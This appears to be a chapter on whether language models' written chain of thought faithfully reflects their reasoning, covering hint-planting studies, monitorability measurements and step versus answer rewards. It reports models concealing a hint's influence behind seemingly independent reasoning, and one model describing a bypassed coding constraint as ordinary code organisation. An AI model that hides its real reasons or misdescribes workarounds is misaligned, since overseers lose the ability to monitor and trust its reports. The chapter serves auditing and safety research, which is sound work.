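Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought*, and they call a model trained to produce a long one a *reasoning model*. Like any other explanation, a chain of thought can be plausible without being faithful, as LIME's explanation was for the tumour classifier that used flower measurements. Readers may overlook this because the text is in plain language and looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

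*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. The model may settle on an answer before writing reasons for it. It may need the extra computation it gets from writing the text, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or its choice of words may carry information that a reader wouldn't notice.

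### Cues planted in the prompt

Researchers can test whether a model makes up its reasons after choosing an answer by planting a cue in the prompt, much as they plant shortcuts in training data. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues did this with BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They included a few solved examples in each prompt and arranged the options so that the correct answer was always "A". This shortcut worked for every example, but not reliably for new questions. With four options in random order, a model that always chose "A" would be right only about a quarter of the time.

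Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that such cues systematically influenced the models' answers but didn't appear in the written reasoning. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes the reasoning as a selective reading of the evidence that led to a seemingly predetermined conclusion.

Early reasoning models did better on this kind of test. In January 2025, Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence in 59% of the cases where the cue had affected its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model.

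Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues found lower rates of acknowledgement. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so detail was not evidence of faithfulness.

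### Twelve open models in 2026

Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each kind of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

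| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Tags in the question gave this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 |

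The overall rate was 69.7%, and models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size did not explain the differences. Two models with 32 billion weights each had rates of 81.0% and 56.3%.

These rates depend heavily on how one defines an acknowledgement. Young's second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models. It gave 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% under the first method, probably because the models often mentioned the professor but then presented the answer as the result of their own analysis. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the hints may have been more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, or the model may have changed since the earlier study. Rates from different studies are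 therefore not directly comparable.

An auditor who reads only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgements of the hint. In a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this difference as suppression, though final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of it.

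Because all the hints were wrong, the experiment doesn't show how often models acknowledge a hint that helps them. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Some of those omissions may be harmless, because a model led to the right answer can often find a valid argument for it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For instance, a model might accurately write down the argument it used to rule out two of four options, but omit that it used the hint to choose between the other two.

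### Tests without planted hints

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for it on standard benchmarks without adding hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. If it answers "yes" to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a different argument for each, at least one argument is wrong, and something else probably determined the answer. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but they were still not entirely faithful.

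Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. A second model predicts how the first will answer a changed version of the input, once with the explanation and once without it. If 70% of the predictions are right without the explanation and 80% are right with it, the explanation has corrected a third of the errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) found that explanations corrected about a third of the errors for the best models tested, and as little as 11% for the others. The results were similar with the chain of thought in place of an explanation written for the user.

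*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit. It applied the test to open-ended prompts on which models had made mistakes or behaved oddly, and explanations from two Qwen models didn't help any of the five predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. The results may differ because Mayne and colleagues studied classification of tabular data. Auditors usually want to explain odd cases, so the negative result is more relevant to them.

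### When the model needs the text

Written reasoning is more likely to be informative when the model can't do the task without it. Researchers test whether the model needs its reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. If a model is right 90% of the time with its reasoning and 88% without it, the reasoning contributes to very few of the answers. If accuracy drops to 20% instead, most of the correct answers depend on something that happens while the model writes.

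Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Neither extra computation alone nor the exact wording of the reasoning seemed to explain why it improved their answers, which is some evidence that its meaning mattered. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

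Models have since become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) measured this with more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They estimated how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate and no written reasoning. For GPT-5.5 this was just over three minutes, and the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every year for six years. Gould and Ward's median projection was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

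Progress may already be much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the model can do tasks about ten times as long without written reasoning as earlier models could. A tenfold increase from three minutes would be half an hour, more than Gould and Ward projected for 2030, although the two sets of tests may not be comparable.

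### OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model has lower *monitorability* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer what a model did, and why, from the text it produces.

OpenAI measured it by having another model act as the monitor and answer questions about Astra's work. In some tests the monitor had to decide whether a change to the prompt, such as a hint, had influenced the answer. In others it had to identify the steps that Astra had taken, or predict a property of the result, such as whether Astra had cheated on a programming task. The score is essentially

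(share of real cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly cleared).

A monitor that detects 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and random guessing scores at most 0.25.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra's reasoning was often short or even empty and left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. This fits the view that the chain of thought is most useful when the model needs it, and OpenAI reports that Astra doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that a task requires.

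In two tests the gap remained even for long reasoning. In one, a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the change. Turpin and colleagues saw the same thing in models three years older. Astra's final answers to these questions cited the change more often than Sol's did, the opposite of the pattern Young found. An auditor should therefore read both the reasoning and the answer.

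OpenAI also tested how well the models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. If a model can easily control the form of its written reasoning, an auditor has less reason to trust that reasoning as a record. Training against the written reasoning can also make it less informative, as Davies and Bearman warn, just as a heatmap becomes weak evidence once a correction has targeted it. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra and was still looking for the cause.

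Other developers' reports are mixed. In May 2026, Anthropic judged that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflected its later behaviour well. That is encouraging, but a model can follow its written plan without having written why it chose it. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though it describes the reasoning as legible and informative. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies reports a full set of faithfulness tests, and that their methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Most of the figures come from tests that outsiders can't repeat. If the written reasoning reveals too little, an auditor can examine the model's activations with linear probes or sparse autoencoders, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

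### Right answers from wrong steps

Even a faithful account can contain a bad argument. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64. It strikes out the 6 in both numbers and gets 1/4, which is correct. If the text describes exactly what the model did, it is faithful, but the step is invalid. The same rule turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the answer is 1/3. Faithfulness and validity are therefore separate questions:

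| | Valid steps | Invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model divides both numbers by 16 and writes this down | The model strikes out the 6s and writes this down |
| Unfaithful | The model copies 1/4 from a hint and writes that it divided by 16 | The model copies 1/4 from a hint and writes that it struck out the 6s |

A grader that checks only the final answer gives all four cases full marks. The earlier experiments by Lanham and colleagues deliberately produced many such cases. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that the models could still reach the correct answer after the researchers put errors into their reasoning. When they did, they must either have ignored the faulty step or corrected it without writing down the correction.

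Medical benchmark questions that Gu and colleagues asked without their images show how easily a model can give a correct answer with false reasons. If a model gives the right diagnosis for a scan it never received, any step that describes the scan is invented, yet the answer key marks the response as correct. In programming, passing the tests is the equivalent of a correct final answer. One OpenAI evaluation uses coding tasks that a model can complete only by getting round a constraint. Astra often described its workaround as a normal way to organise code, while Sol was more explicit that it was bypassing the constraint.

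### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming because answers are easy to check. But a solution that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

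Suppose a share v of the attempts use valid steps and always reach the right answer, while the rest use invalid steps and are right with probability g. The share of rewarded attempts that contain invalid steps is then

(1 − v)g / [v + (1 − v)g].

| Attempts with valid steps | Invalid share of rewarded attempts, four options (g = 0.25) | Invalid share, open answers (g = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
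| 25% | 43% | 6% |
| 5% | 83% | 28% |

The problem is worst on hard questions with few options, where most of the reasoning that training reinforces may be bad. Lucky guesses partly cancel out over many questions, because an invalid method that succeeds on one will fail on others. But the model can learn a shortcut that works on most of the training questions.

There is some evidence that rewarding correct answers affects the reasoning a model writes, although the studies measured faithfulness and not validity. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on answers improved faithfulness modestly and then stopped helping. When such training made a model exploit hints more often, the model acknowledged them less than 2% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a more recent study in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by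 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. The two studies disagree about whether this training raises or lowers faithfulness overall, but in both, a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the effect.

The alternative is to grade each step. A grader might give the three steps of a solution a 95%, 90% and 20% chance of being valid. Multiplying these gives a reward of 0.17, whereas checking only the answer would give 1 if the last line happened to be right. Young reports that Lightman and colleagues found that supervising the steps worked better than supervising the outcome in mathematics. Step rewards also show where a failed attempt went wrong, so they can give credit for a sound start.

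Step rewards cost more, however, and the grader's errors add up. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, it will reject at least one step in 18% of sound ten-step solutions and in 64% of sound fifty-step ones. A model may also learn to write steps that get high marks without being valid. In mathematics, a developer can limit this by having a program check formal proofs, but in medicine, two doctors may disagree about whether a step in a diagnosis is justified. Step rewards also don't make the reasoning faithful. A model that copies an answer from a hint and then writes a textbook derivation would get full marks from a grader that checks each step, as well as from one that checks only the final answer.

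The five disclosures that Davies and Bearman recommend do not include a score for the validity of a model's steps, so an auditor has to measure directly how often the model reaches right answers by wrong steps. The auditor might give the model 200 problems, of which it answers 180 correctly, and ask experts to grade the reasoning behind those 180. If the experts reject 30, accuracy falls from 90% to 75% when valid steps are also required. In that case, about 17% of the right answers rest on invalid steps, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 22%. The auditor can then change the numbers in those 30 problems and ask again, since a model that simplifies fractions by striking out matching digits will get nearly all the new ones wrong.
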